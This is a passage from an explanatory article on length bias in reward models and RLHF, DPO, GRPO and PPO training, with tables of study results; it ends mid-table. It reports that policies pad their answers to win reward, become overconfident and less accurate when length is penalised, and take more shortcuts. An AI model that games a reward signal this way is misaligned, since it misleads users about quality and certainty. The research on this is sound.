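| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
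| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, a reward model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, fits the old description of reward models as preferring longer answers. It does no better than chance when the two solutions are about the same length, but appears competent when the correct one is long. The other four models are much newer, and all do worse when the correct solution is long. The AllenAI model's accuracy drops by 25 percentage points, almost to chance.

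The concise correct solutions are about as long as the incorrect ones, so the first column shows how well a reward model does when length barely helps or hinders it. In the second column, the correct solution is 2.6 times as long as the incorrect one. Fein and colleagues didn't test a padded incorrect solution against a concise correct one. Judging by these figures, DeBERTa would probably do very badly on that comparison, and the newer models might do very well only because the correct solution is shorter.

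Some of the drop may be deserved. A 477-word solution to a school problem is a worse answer than a 171-word one, and a good reward model might give it a lower score. Fein and colleagues accept this, but they argue that padding shouldn't push a correct solution below an incorrect one. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, which would weaken their argument. The researchers checked that the original solutions were correct, but the small Llama model wrote the long versions afterwards. A model that gets some of these problems wrong could also garble a correct solution while lengthening it.

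Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. The developers of the newer models had selected data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and may have overcorrected. This explanation is plausible, but comparing five finished models can't confirm it.

The newer models still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, a test that covers safety, reasoning and ordinary chat. The rank correlations between length and score were 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those figures mix answers to different questions, some of which need long answers, so it is fairer to compare many answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 answers to each of 512 everyday requests, and the newer models' average correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Singhal and colleagues found much higher correlations in 2023, from 0.55 to 0.72, though the requests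 and the models that wrote the answers were also different.

Together, the studies suggest that preference data can easily produce a reward model that overvalues length, and reliably did in 2023. Whether a reward model overvalues length today depends on how its developers chose the data and on the type of question. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured padded answers to general questions, while a later generation from the same Skywork family gave padded mathematics answers lower scores.

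### Removing length from inside a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no retraining and works in both directions. It changes the reward model's last hidden state before the score. The researchers averaged these hidden states over the verbose correct solutions, averaged them again over the concise correct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Because both groups answer the same questions correctly, the difference should mostly reflect verbosity. Scaled to length 1, it gives a direction p. For any new answer with hidden state h, the correction subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

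h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then computes its score from h′ in the usual way.

This can only work if the model represents length in a simple form, and it seems to. A simple classifier could distinguish verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly using the hidden states of the four newer models. After the researchers removed a single direction from those states, the classifier did little better than chance on most of the models, though length was still clearly detectable in the smallest Skywork model. Agreement with the user's opinion was much harder to isolate, and removing a direction for it also damaged useful behaviour.

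On the mathematics problems, the correction shrank the difference between the concise and verbose cases from 34 points to 1 for DeBERTa, from 25 to 6 for the AllenAI model, and from 12 and 14 to about 3 for the two Skywork models based on Qwen. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference fell only from 7.5 to 5.5, which could be due to chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

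A reward model can be neutral about length and still judge answers poorly. After the correction, DeBERTa picked the correct solution 46% of the time when that solution was concise and 47% of the time when it was verbose. Once it could no longer rely on length, it had no other basis for choosing.

The correction also affects models differently. On RewardBench 2, it cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For the AllenAI model, which had penalized long answers, it raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Someone looking only at that correlation would conclude that the correction had made the AllenAI model more biased.

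The last test was closer to how developers use reward models. A small chatbot wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 new mathematics problems, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. With the correction, the average correlation between score and length, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose share rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models had almost no length bias on these problems before the correction, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

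## How preference training lengthens answers, and how trainers correct it

A reward model affects users only after a developer uses its scores to train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training raises the probability of the tokens in the chatbot's high-scoring answers and lowers the probability of those in its low-scoring answers. The chatbot then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the chatbot the *policy* during this process because it chooses the next token.

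### How a small bias grows

A policy that chased the score freely could end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the chatbot as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The policy maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here R(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers, and β sets the price of moving. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy that does best under this rule:

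π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y) ÷ β)

The formula multiplies π_ref, the starting model's probability of writing each answer, by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When β is small, a small difference in score produces a very large difference in the factor.

Suppose the starting model writes a one-paragraph answer 90% of the time and an equally good answer of twice the length 10% of the time, and the longer answer scores 0.41 points higher, as in the earlier example of raters with a mild preference for length. With β at 1, the best policy writes the long answer 14% of the time. With β at 0.12 it does so 77% of the time, and with β at 0.04 more than 99.9% of the time. Singhal and colleagues used the last two values in their cautious and standard training runs, respectively. Real training stops short of the best policy, so these figures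 show the direction of the pressure and are not a forecast. The scale of the scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can amplify the bias further. It samples several answers to one request, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the answers are equally good and their scores differ only by a small bonus for length, the division makes that bonus count as much as a real difference in quality would in another group.

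### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect by training chatbots on their three reward models with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. To see where the gains in reward came from, they grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the scores within each band before and after training. A gain within a band can't come from a shift to longer answers.

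| Preference data | Average tokens before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, training raised the average score by 0.82 points, but only 0.02 points (2%) of that gain remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. In a run with β set to 0.12, which kept the answers shorter, the figure was 15%. The Stack Exchange answers were close to the length limit from the start, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

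For the last column, the researchers threw out the reward model and scored each answer with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ L − 1|

In the formula, L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1 and an answer half that long scores 0.5, regardless of content. To calculate the win rates, OpenAI models stood in for human raters and chose between the trained policy's answers and the starting model's on 500 requests per dataset. By this measure, the formula did as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

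The other results suggest that the AI raters didn't simply prefer long text. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary policy. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Training on length without the KL penalty gave 167 tokens and 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty keeps the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, a reward for length can improve content by accident. That makes the ordinary reward models look worse, since they had far more to learn from and did no better.

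Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, whose answers averaged 668 tokens on AlpacaEval before this training. The average fell to between 434 and 440 tokens after training with a program that checks results. With a reward model, it fell to 400 tokens when the training requests were mathematics problems and rose to 729 when they were chat requests.

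### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It rests on turning the formula for the best policy around. If a policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal what that reward must be:

R(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the request

The last term cancels when two answers to the same request compete, so the ratio of probabilities can serve as the score. This *implicit reward* goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the chatbot itself until the formula predicts the raters' choices. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the quantity to minimise is

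−log σ(β log(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)))

where σ is the logistic function.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term for each token. The two egg answers are about 13 and 270 tokens long. If training makes every token 5% more probable and β is 0.1, the short answer's implicit reward rises by 0.06 points and the long answer's by 1.3, about twenty times as much. The reward of a long losing answer can also fall further. But if winners are usually a little longer than losers, the easiest way to fit the data may be to favour long answers in general.

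Preference training can make answers much longer even when the preferred answers in the data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and summaries of Reddit posts, where the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. A small Pythia model trained on this data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β made them longer still.

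The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answer pairs that raters had compared, so checking only that data would not have revealed the length bias. On answers that the trained policy wrote itself, which were unlike those the raters had seen, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward.

Park and colleagues corrected it by subtracting α points per token from the reward that the policy maximises. Carried through the same algebra, this changes the loss to

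−log σ(β log(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)) + α|w| − α|l|)

where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the two answers. The plus sign in front of α|w| looks wrong at first, since it seems to favour a long winner. It works as an excuse. If the winner is longer, the formula already attributes part of the win to length, and the policy has less left to learn from that pair. Suppose α is 0.01, the answers differ by 100 tokens and training has just begun. The strength of the update, which would be 0.5 under ordinary DPO, is 0.27 when the longer answer won and 0.73 when the shorter one did.

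The corrected policies still wrote slightly longer answers than the starting model, but the increase was much smaller than under ordinary DPO. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were about the same as ordinary DPO's. When Park and colleagues compared runs with similar average lengths, the corrected ones had win rates almost 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. Ordinary DPO reached its best dialogue score within the first tenth of a pass through the data and then only became wordier, whereas the corrected run kept improving. These results come from one model with 2.8 billion weights and two fairly small datasets.

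Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the reward itself. They dropped the starting model from the formula and replaced the sum over tokens with an average:

reward = (β ÷ |y|) × log π(y | x)

The loss scores each answer by its average log probability per token, so making 270 tokens each 5% more probable raises the score no more than doing the same to 13 tokens. It also requires the winner to lead by a fixed margin. Without the division by length, the score would be a sum of log probabilities, which falls as a text grows, so training would have to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the longer answer won. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, a model based on Mistral-7B wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 21.5% to 11.9%.

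Averaging stops extra tokens from earning extra reward, but it doesn't penalize them. The rank correlation between answers' length and their average log probability was 0.82 without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, though Meng and colleagues warn that this correlation is an imperfect guide to how much a model writes. Despite SimPO's lower correlation, SimPO and DPO produced answers of almost the same average length when applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1,825 and 1,837, against 1,899 before training), and SimPO lengthened Gemma-2-9B's answers by 17%.

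### Charging for length

When training uses a separate score, the simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from it for every token, but this is easy to get wrong. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty, training failed on WebGPT and Stack Exchange because the reward never improved. On RLCD, the average answer fell from 94 tokens to 72, but AI raters preferred the penalized policy's answers to the ordinary policy's only 44% of the time.

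Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain why such penalties fail in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Subtracting points per token rewards the policy for every token it cuts, even from a bad answer, and cutting text is much easier to learn than improving it. In their experiments, the policy quickly shortened its answers, and the underlying reward fell at every penalty strength they tried.

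Their alternative multiplies the reward instead:

new reward = reward × 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length of the group)

The group consists of the policy's own answers to the same request, so the length standard is looser for questions that call for long answers. With α at 1, an answer of average length with a reward of 0.9 gets 0.45 after the length adjustment, and halving its length raises that to 0.60. The same cut adds less than 0.02 for an answer with a reward of 0.1, so a policy gains little by being brief and useless. Li and colleagues also limit α so that the best-scoring answers of average length still count as better than the rest of their group.

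In a test on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, ordinary GRPO training doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the correction, the average ended at 1,178 tokens and the reward rose about as much. The newest refinement, in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), gives conciseness more weight when the good answers to a request are close in quality and less when one is clearly better.

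Multiplying or dividing a score by a function of length to penalize long answers works only when the score is positive. A score of −2 divided by the square root of the length is −0.2 for an answer of 100 tokens and −0.1 for one of 400, so the longer answer scores higher. *GIFT* (2025) used this kind of division to counter length bias, but its 7-billion-weight model still wrote answers averaging 4,291 tokens, compared with 2,203 under ordinary GRPO. GIFT differs from GRPO in other ways too, so the division may not have caused the longer answers.

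### Teaching the reward model to ignore length

A penalty counteracts the reward model's length bias without changing the model itself. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead tried to remove the bias by training the model on pairs that separate length from content. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for instance by adding or deleting filler. Others made the content worse at the same length, for instance by removing details or substituting wrong information.

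The researchers used the first set to test whether length determined a reward model's choice. If the model preferred A to B but reversed its choice in more than half of the comparisons with reworded versions, they attributed the original preference to length. This happened with 47% of the pairs. The figure would probably be lower for preference data as a whole, because the sample contained only pairs in which the longer answer had won.

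The pairs that failed the test became training data. If the reward model had preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, the new pair consisted of B and a version of A cut to B's length, with B labelled the winner. Other pairs taught the model to prefer an answer to a damaged copy of the same length. Relabelling B as the winner goes beyond the evidence, because a reversal shows that the model relied on length, not that B was the better answer.

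A policy trained with the original reward model averaged 2,048 on AlpacaEval's length measure, and one trained with the corrected model averaged 1,118. With the corrected model, the policy's win rate against a Llama 2 chatbot rose from 28% to 33%, or from 19% to 37% after an adjustment for length. The improvement is surprising because the corrected reward model did about as well as guessing on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. It was right 50.6% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%. Removing the pressure toward longer answers may have helped the policy more than anything the reward model had learned about quality.

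The method also failed when Kim and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power. On pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, this version was right 24.8% of the time, no better than the uncorrected model's 24.9%. Full retraining raised the figure to 49.3%.

Ignoring length altogether is a mistake if people have good reasons to want more text for some questions. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where readers tend to want a fuller answer, with a question about what makes garlic taste hot. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), gives the reward model three outputs:

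reward = quality(x, y) + weight(x) × length preference(x, y)

Training pushes the quality score toward no correlation with length and the length score toward a strong one. The weight depends only on the request, so the model can learn to count length for one question and ignore it for another.

The researchers used WebGPT data to compare ALBM with an ordinary reward model, the data balancing that Singhal and colleagues had tried, and ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality from length and then discards the length part.

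| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Average answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

The starting model's answers had an average length of 198. Training with ALBM made them 15% longer, while training with the ordinary reward model made them 32% longer. When GPT-4o compared answers from the two trained policies, it preferred the ALBM policy's in 37% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 28%. The policy trained on balanced data gave the shortest answers, winning 25% of its comparisons and losing 45%.

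ALBM is a compromise. It makes more mistakes than the ordinary model on length-sensitive pairs, and more than either rival correction on length-neutral ones. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so these labels describe how each comparison turned out and only indirectly reflect what the question called for. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The researchers also report that some combinations of model and data had no length problem to begin with.

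### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

These methods all target length, and most of the tests above measured whether answers got shorter and whether a judge still liked them. Lamparth and colleagues looked at what else changed. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

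| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers 17% shorter, but the model also grew more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct, as the chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

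Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Length, confidence and agreement with the user tend to occur together in answers, and a reward model may give higher scores for each of them, whether or not it improves the answer. When training penalises length, the policy shifts towards the other traits to raise its score. Dropping hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" reduces the length penalty and makes the answer sound more confident, which reward models tend to score higher.

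The explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. A small model forced to answer briefly may skip intermediate steps that would have led it to the right fact, which would lower accuracy without making its answers more confident. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that one led to the other. It also covers only one small policy and one reward model. The expected shift toward agreeing with users didn't appear. In a separate test of eight models, however, answers that sided with a person at fault in a quarrel were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't.

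The researchers also prove that the usual tests of corrections can't detect the problem. Most tests run a reward model before and after correction on a fixed collection of answers, but a trained policy writes different answers. The researchers construct four cases that even a perfect measure of quality could not distinguish using the fixed collection. In the first, the correction succeeds. In the second, it succeeds but increases some other bias. In the third, it only moves the bias, and in the fourth, it goes too far and makes the answers worse.

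A published method for removing length bias reduced the average correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But among answers to the same request, the four newer models then tended to score shorter ones higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to test a corrected reward by training a policy with it, or at least using it to pick the best of many answers, and comparing the results with those from the uncorrected reward. They recommend measuring accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with the user, repeating the test with at least two different starting models, and reporting whether the correction changed the scale of the scores. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed. Five made answers worse in at least one setting.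 The developers of twelve others reported better answers but did not track other biases, and the developers of the rest never measured the quality of the policy's answers. Even the full test covers only the listed features, so an unmeasured bias could still grow.

### What developers have disclosed

NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the clearest published account of length control in a released model. Responses grew longer during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning rather than the visible answer, so NVIDIA added Group Relative Length Control. This method compares each response's length with that of other responses to the same request and adjusts the reward accordingly. It gives a bonus for conciseness only to responses of sufficient quality. NVIDIA reports that the method cut verbosity by 30%.

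DPO is common in openly released models. Park and colleagues found that nine of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in 2024 were trained with it, but their count doesn't show how many of those developers corrected for length. SimPO's inventors released their own version of Google's Gemma 2, but that isn't evidence that Google uses the method. Companies also publish research on corrections without tying it to a product. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a paper from Meta and the University of Chicago, Wang, Zhao and colleagues sort answers into bands by length and penalise a reward model whose scores are distributed differently from band to band. They present this as an addition to existing training, not as part of a Meta chatbot.

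Some developers disclose little about their preference training. In 2024, Meng and colleagues noted that the preference training behind Mistral's 7B instruction model was not public. None of these studies establishes which corrections, if any, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so this evidence can't link a change in the length of those chatbots' answers to a particular method.

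## How reasoning modes change the length of answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a computer program scores the answers instead of a reward model, so a reward model's length bias has no influence. The program typically gives a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. Although this reward does not depend on length, models trained this way can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short visible answer.

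The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training as its results improved, and it began to stop and correct itself more often. Many researchers took the extra length as a sign that it was learning to reason.

### Why reasoning grows during training

Extra steps can make a correct result more likely. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a problem with many steps is easier if the model writes down intermediate results and builds on them. It can also check its work. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and checking lets it fix a third of its failures, its success rate rises to about 53%. Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable, and because attempts that include checking succeed more often, the model learns to check more.

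A model can already check its work before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "wait". R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it corrected itself.

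Training does not always make responses longer. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes training with PPO and a KL penalty that accumulates with every token, which makes long responses less rewarding. When the researchers added an explicit reward for length, responses consistently became longer and more detailed. Without it, they did so in only some settings. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) notes that training on mathematics often shortens responses at first, with no loss of accuracy. Something besides the usefulness of long reasoning must therefore be affecting length, possibly the arithmetic of the training algorithms.

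### How GRPO goes easy on long wrong answers

GRPO calculates each attempt's *advantage* by comparing its reward with those of the rest of its group, as it does in preference training. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, which makes its tokens more probable. The seven wrong attempts each get −0.38, which makes their tokens less probable.

The original formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues noticed that this changes how strongly training acts on each token:

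| | 100-token attempt | 1,000-token attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, advantage +1 | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong, advantage −1 | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong attempt only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. Among correct attempts, the same division by length favours the short ones. The net effect depends on how often the model succeeds. Most attempts at hard problems fail, and *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a resulting pressure towards longer responses that lasts until the model can solve most of the questions.

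Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the attempt's length. With a constant of 1,000, every token of a wrong attempt with an advantage of −1 gets −0.001, whether the attempt is 100 or 1,000 tokens long. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

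Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on five benchmarks much shorter without hurting accuracy. In a test on a Llama model, GRPO raised accuracy and length together, which could easily be mistaken for the model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO removed much of the added length.

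That is good evidence that the formula matters, but the comparison removed both divisions at once, so it can't separate their effects. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a simpler training method and found that a model trained on correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. The effect may not be large, though. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect attempts roughly balance each other in GRPO, and that the bias is more serious in a variant called GSPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer and accuracy doesn't improve.

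### A parallel effect in PPO

PPO's published formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect the division was carried over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training text has the same fixed length.

Fatemi and colleagues worked out the consequences. PPO compares the final reward with what the model's training software expected, and spreads the difference, R, backwards over the tokens. A setting called λ, commonly 0.95, controls how quickly it fades. If the expectation hardly changed along the way, the last token gets R, the one before it 0.95R, the next 0.9025R, and so on. For a long response these add up to R ÷ (1 − λ), or 20R, however many tokens there are. Dividing by the length T gives

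average loss ≈ −R ÷ (T × (1 − λ))

For a wrong answer with an R of −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the model is failing and short ones when it is succeeding. If λ is 1, the reward signal does not fade across tokens and the loss no longer depends on length, but training becomes much noisier.

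To test this, they trained a small DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its answers kept earning a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, under the formula above, longer responses would lower the loss regardless of why they got longer.

The fading suggests a more direct explanation, which is that a wrong answer mostly trains the model not to stop where it stopped. The last token of a finished response is the end-of-turn token, which gets the full penalty for a wrong answer, while a token 100 places earlier gets less than 1% of it. Fatemi and colleagues prove a related result for GRPO: after a wrong answer, making the end-of-turn token less probable reduces the loss.

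They also dispute Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO, because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. These two effects cancel out in the response's total weight, which is 1 in both columns of the table above, but training still acts more weakly on each token of the longer response. Both accounts predict longer wrong answers.

The algorithms behave differently on problems that are far too hard for the model. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty still affects the model. On four unsolvable problems, GRPO shortened the small DeepSeek model's responses to fewer than 80 tokens.

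### How trainers shorten reasoning

If failures lengthen reasoning and successes shorten it, then a model should become more concise when it trains on problems that it can sometimes solve. Fatemi and colleagues tried this by giving two DeepSeek reasoning models a second round of PPO on just eight mathematics problems, with no penalty for length. These are the results for the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights:

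| Test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% |

Average response length across the four tests fell by 54%, and by 40% for a larger model with 7 billion weights. Both models lost between one and three points on every mathematics test, but large gains on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised their average accuracy slightly. Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved. They chose which saved versions of the models to report by looking for short responses with reasonable accuracy.

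Most other methods put length into the reward. The simplest gives a correct attempt 1 minus a small penalty per token and a wrong attempt 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that this often lowers performance, in part because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. A method called ALP therefore multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that succeed, so the penalty per token is four times as large on a problem the model solves 80% of the time as on one it solves 20% of the time. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies a similar rule only to attempts close to the maximum length, and it relaxes the penalty only for correct ones.

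Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths. In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens under the best ALP setting, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens with no penalty. A light penalty can save tokens and improve accuracy, but Qwen3-1.7B did as well or slightly better without one.

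To find out why longer reasoning stopped helping, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. As reasoning grew longer, that answer was correct more often, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. But individual answers also varied more, which made any single attempt less dependable, and a chatbot user normally sees only one.

Other trainers set a target length. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, warns that a model rewarded for hitting an exact length can repeat itself to reach it, so a target works better as a ceiling. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the ceiling at the median length of correct attempts at the same problem and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. *LEASH* (2026) increases the penalty while responses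 are above the target and relaxes it when they are below. It cut the average length of reasoning by 60% while keeping performance competitive. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Liu et al., 2026) reports 64% fewer tokens and a 5.3-point gain on AIME 2024 with a method that adjusts to difficulty.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) goes further and rewards length on questions where longer attempts do better. Its formula adds the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, on those questions and subtracts it on questions that favour short reasoning. The paper treats correctness as the main part of the reward, but the length term can be just as large. When length is subtracted, a correct attempt of the maximum length would score 0, about the same as an instant wrong guess.

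### Penalties that wait for accuracy

A model can learn to be brief before it learns to answer correctly, so some training methods make the penalty for long answers depend on accuracy. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that starts shortening responses to a problem only when every sampled attempt at it is correct. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one method that applies length penalties only after the model reaches a target accuracy, and another that switches them off if accuracy drops.

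Even a length penalty that applies only once a problem has become easy enough can do damage, as the developers of a model called Metis-1.6 found. Their report, *Think Twice* (2026), describes a rule that gave a correct attempt a reward of 1 if it was no longer than the median correct attempt and somewhat less if it was longer. A wrong attempt earned 0. If the longer correct attempts earn 0.8 and make up half of the correct ones, the average reward is 0.45 when half of all attempts are correct, and a long correct attempt is well above average. When 90% are correct, the average rises to 0.81. A long correct attempt is then below average, so training makes it less probable even though it is correct.

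In the version of Metis-1.6 that specialised in reasoning, the rule penalised every correct derivation longer than 1,240 tokens. The report attributes a decline in that version to the loss of these longer derivations, many of which needed 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. The developers' remedy is to never let a correct attempt's advantage fall below zero. Training then still reinforces short correct attempts and discourages wrong ones, but it no longer penalises long correct ones. The developers had already finished the reasoning version and didn't retrain it, so its results can't confirm that the remedy works.

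Shorter reasoning can also change behaviour in ways that accuracy tests miss. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments on Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. Models penalised for long reasoning were more likely to disclose that they had used hints planted in test questions, but also more likely to take shortcuts. The researchers found none of the side effects too concerning. Lamparth and colleagues saw a more serious effect, a drop in factual accuracy, when they penalised the length of a chatbot's answers.

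### Whether the visible answer gets longer too

More reasoning could make the visible answer longer or shorter. The model may produce more points to include, or it may work through the problem in its hidden reasoning and give only the result.

Borisov and colleagues found examples of both when they sent several models only the message "1". Olmo-3.1-32B-Think wrote more than 400 words of reasoning about what the user might want, then asked in eight words how it could help. DeepSeek-V3.2 considered asking for clarification in its reasoning but settled on being "helpful and engaging", and replied with a paragraph about the number one.

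The same researchers ran 14 models with reasoning switched on and off. Their measure, YapIndex, is the typical number of characters a model writes beyond a minimal sufficient answer, on requests that need only a short answer. It excludes reasoning text when the provider reports it separately. The table shows results for half of the models, with 95% error ranges.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
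|---|---|---|
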